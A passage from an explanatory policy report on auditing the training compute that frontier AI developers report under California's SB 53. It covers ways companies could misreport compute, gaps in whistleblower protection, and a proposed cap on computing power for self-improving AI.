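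Records like these would make several forms of gaming harder. An auditor could follow the links between jobs to find synthetic data that a developer had left out of a model's total, or to check whether an abandoned run had really contributed nothing to the final model. The number of tokens matters too, because chip-hours alone don't determine the total. A run of 7.7 million H100-hours comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, but only 9.9 × 10^24 at 36%. An auditor who also knew the model's size and the number of tokens could calculate the compute separately and see which figure was right.

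Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough for a company with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure applies to the division of a company's total compute among different uses, and the percentage error for a single model could be much larger. Suppose a company performs 10^27 FLOP in a year and uses 15% of that, or 1.5 × 10^26, to train one model. If 6% of the company's compute were wrongly classified, and all of it belonged to this model, the audit would meet its stated accuracy but put the model's total at 9 × 10^25, below California's threshold.

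Two of the weaknesses that most worry Dean and Larsen would also affect reporting thresholds. A company could use computing outside the audited database, for instance at a partner or a second cloud provider, or it could label work that improves capabilities as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that such mislabeling can happen without outright deception, as staff gradually start choosing whichever classification suits the company.

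### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the most likely source of evidence about a hidden run or a false figure, because the people who schedule the chips know what they are used for. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Contractors lost protection, and the act's special provisions now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs or an accountant who pays for the chips might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect them.

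The special protections also apply only at a frontier developer. If an employee reports that a model secretly exceeded 10^26 operations, their protection would therefore depend on a fact the company disputes. The state could reduce this risk by protecting anyone who reasonably believes their employer has crossed the threshold.

### Moves towards outside verification

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law and conclude that California still has to strengthen the system of evaluation and assessment that verification depends on.

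A new state bill would go further than SB 53. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have proposed limiting the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself. The laboratories would file monthly safety reports, and independent parties would have to verify them. Because the limit applies to a share of a company's computing power rather than to each model's total, a laboratory could not avoid it by keeping its training runs small. However, the laboratory would have a strong reason to classify self-improvement work as something else.
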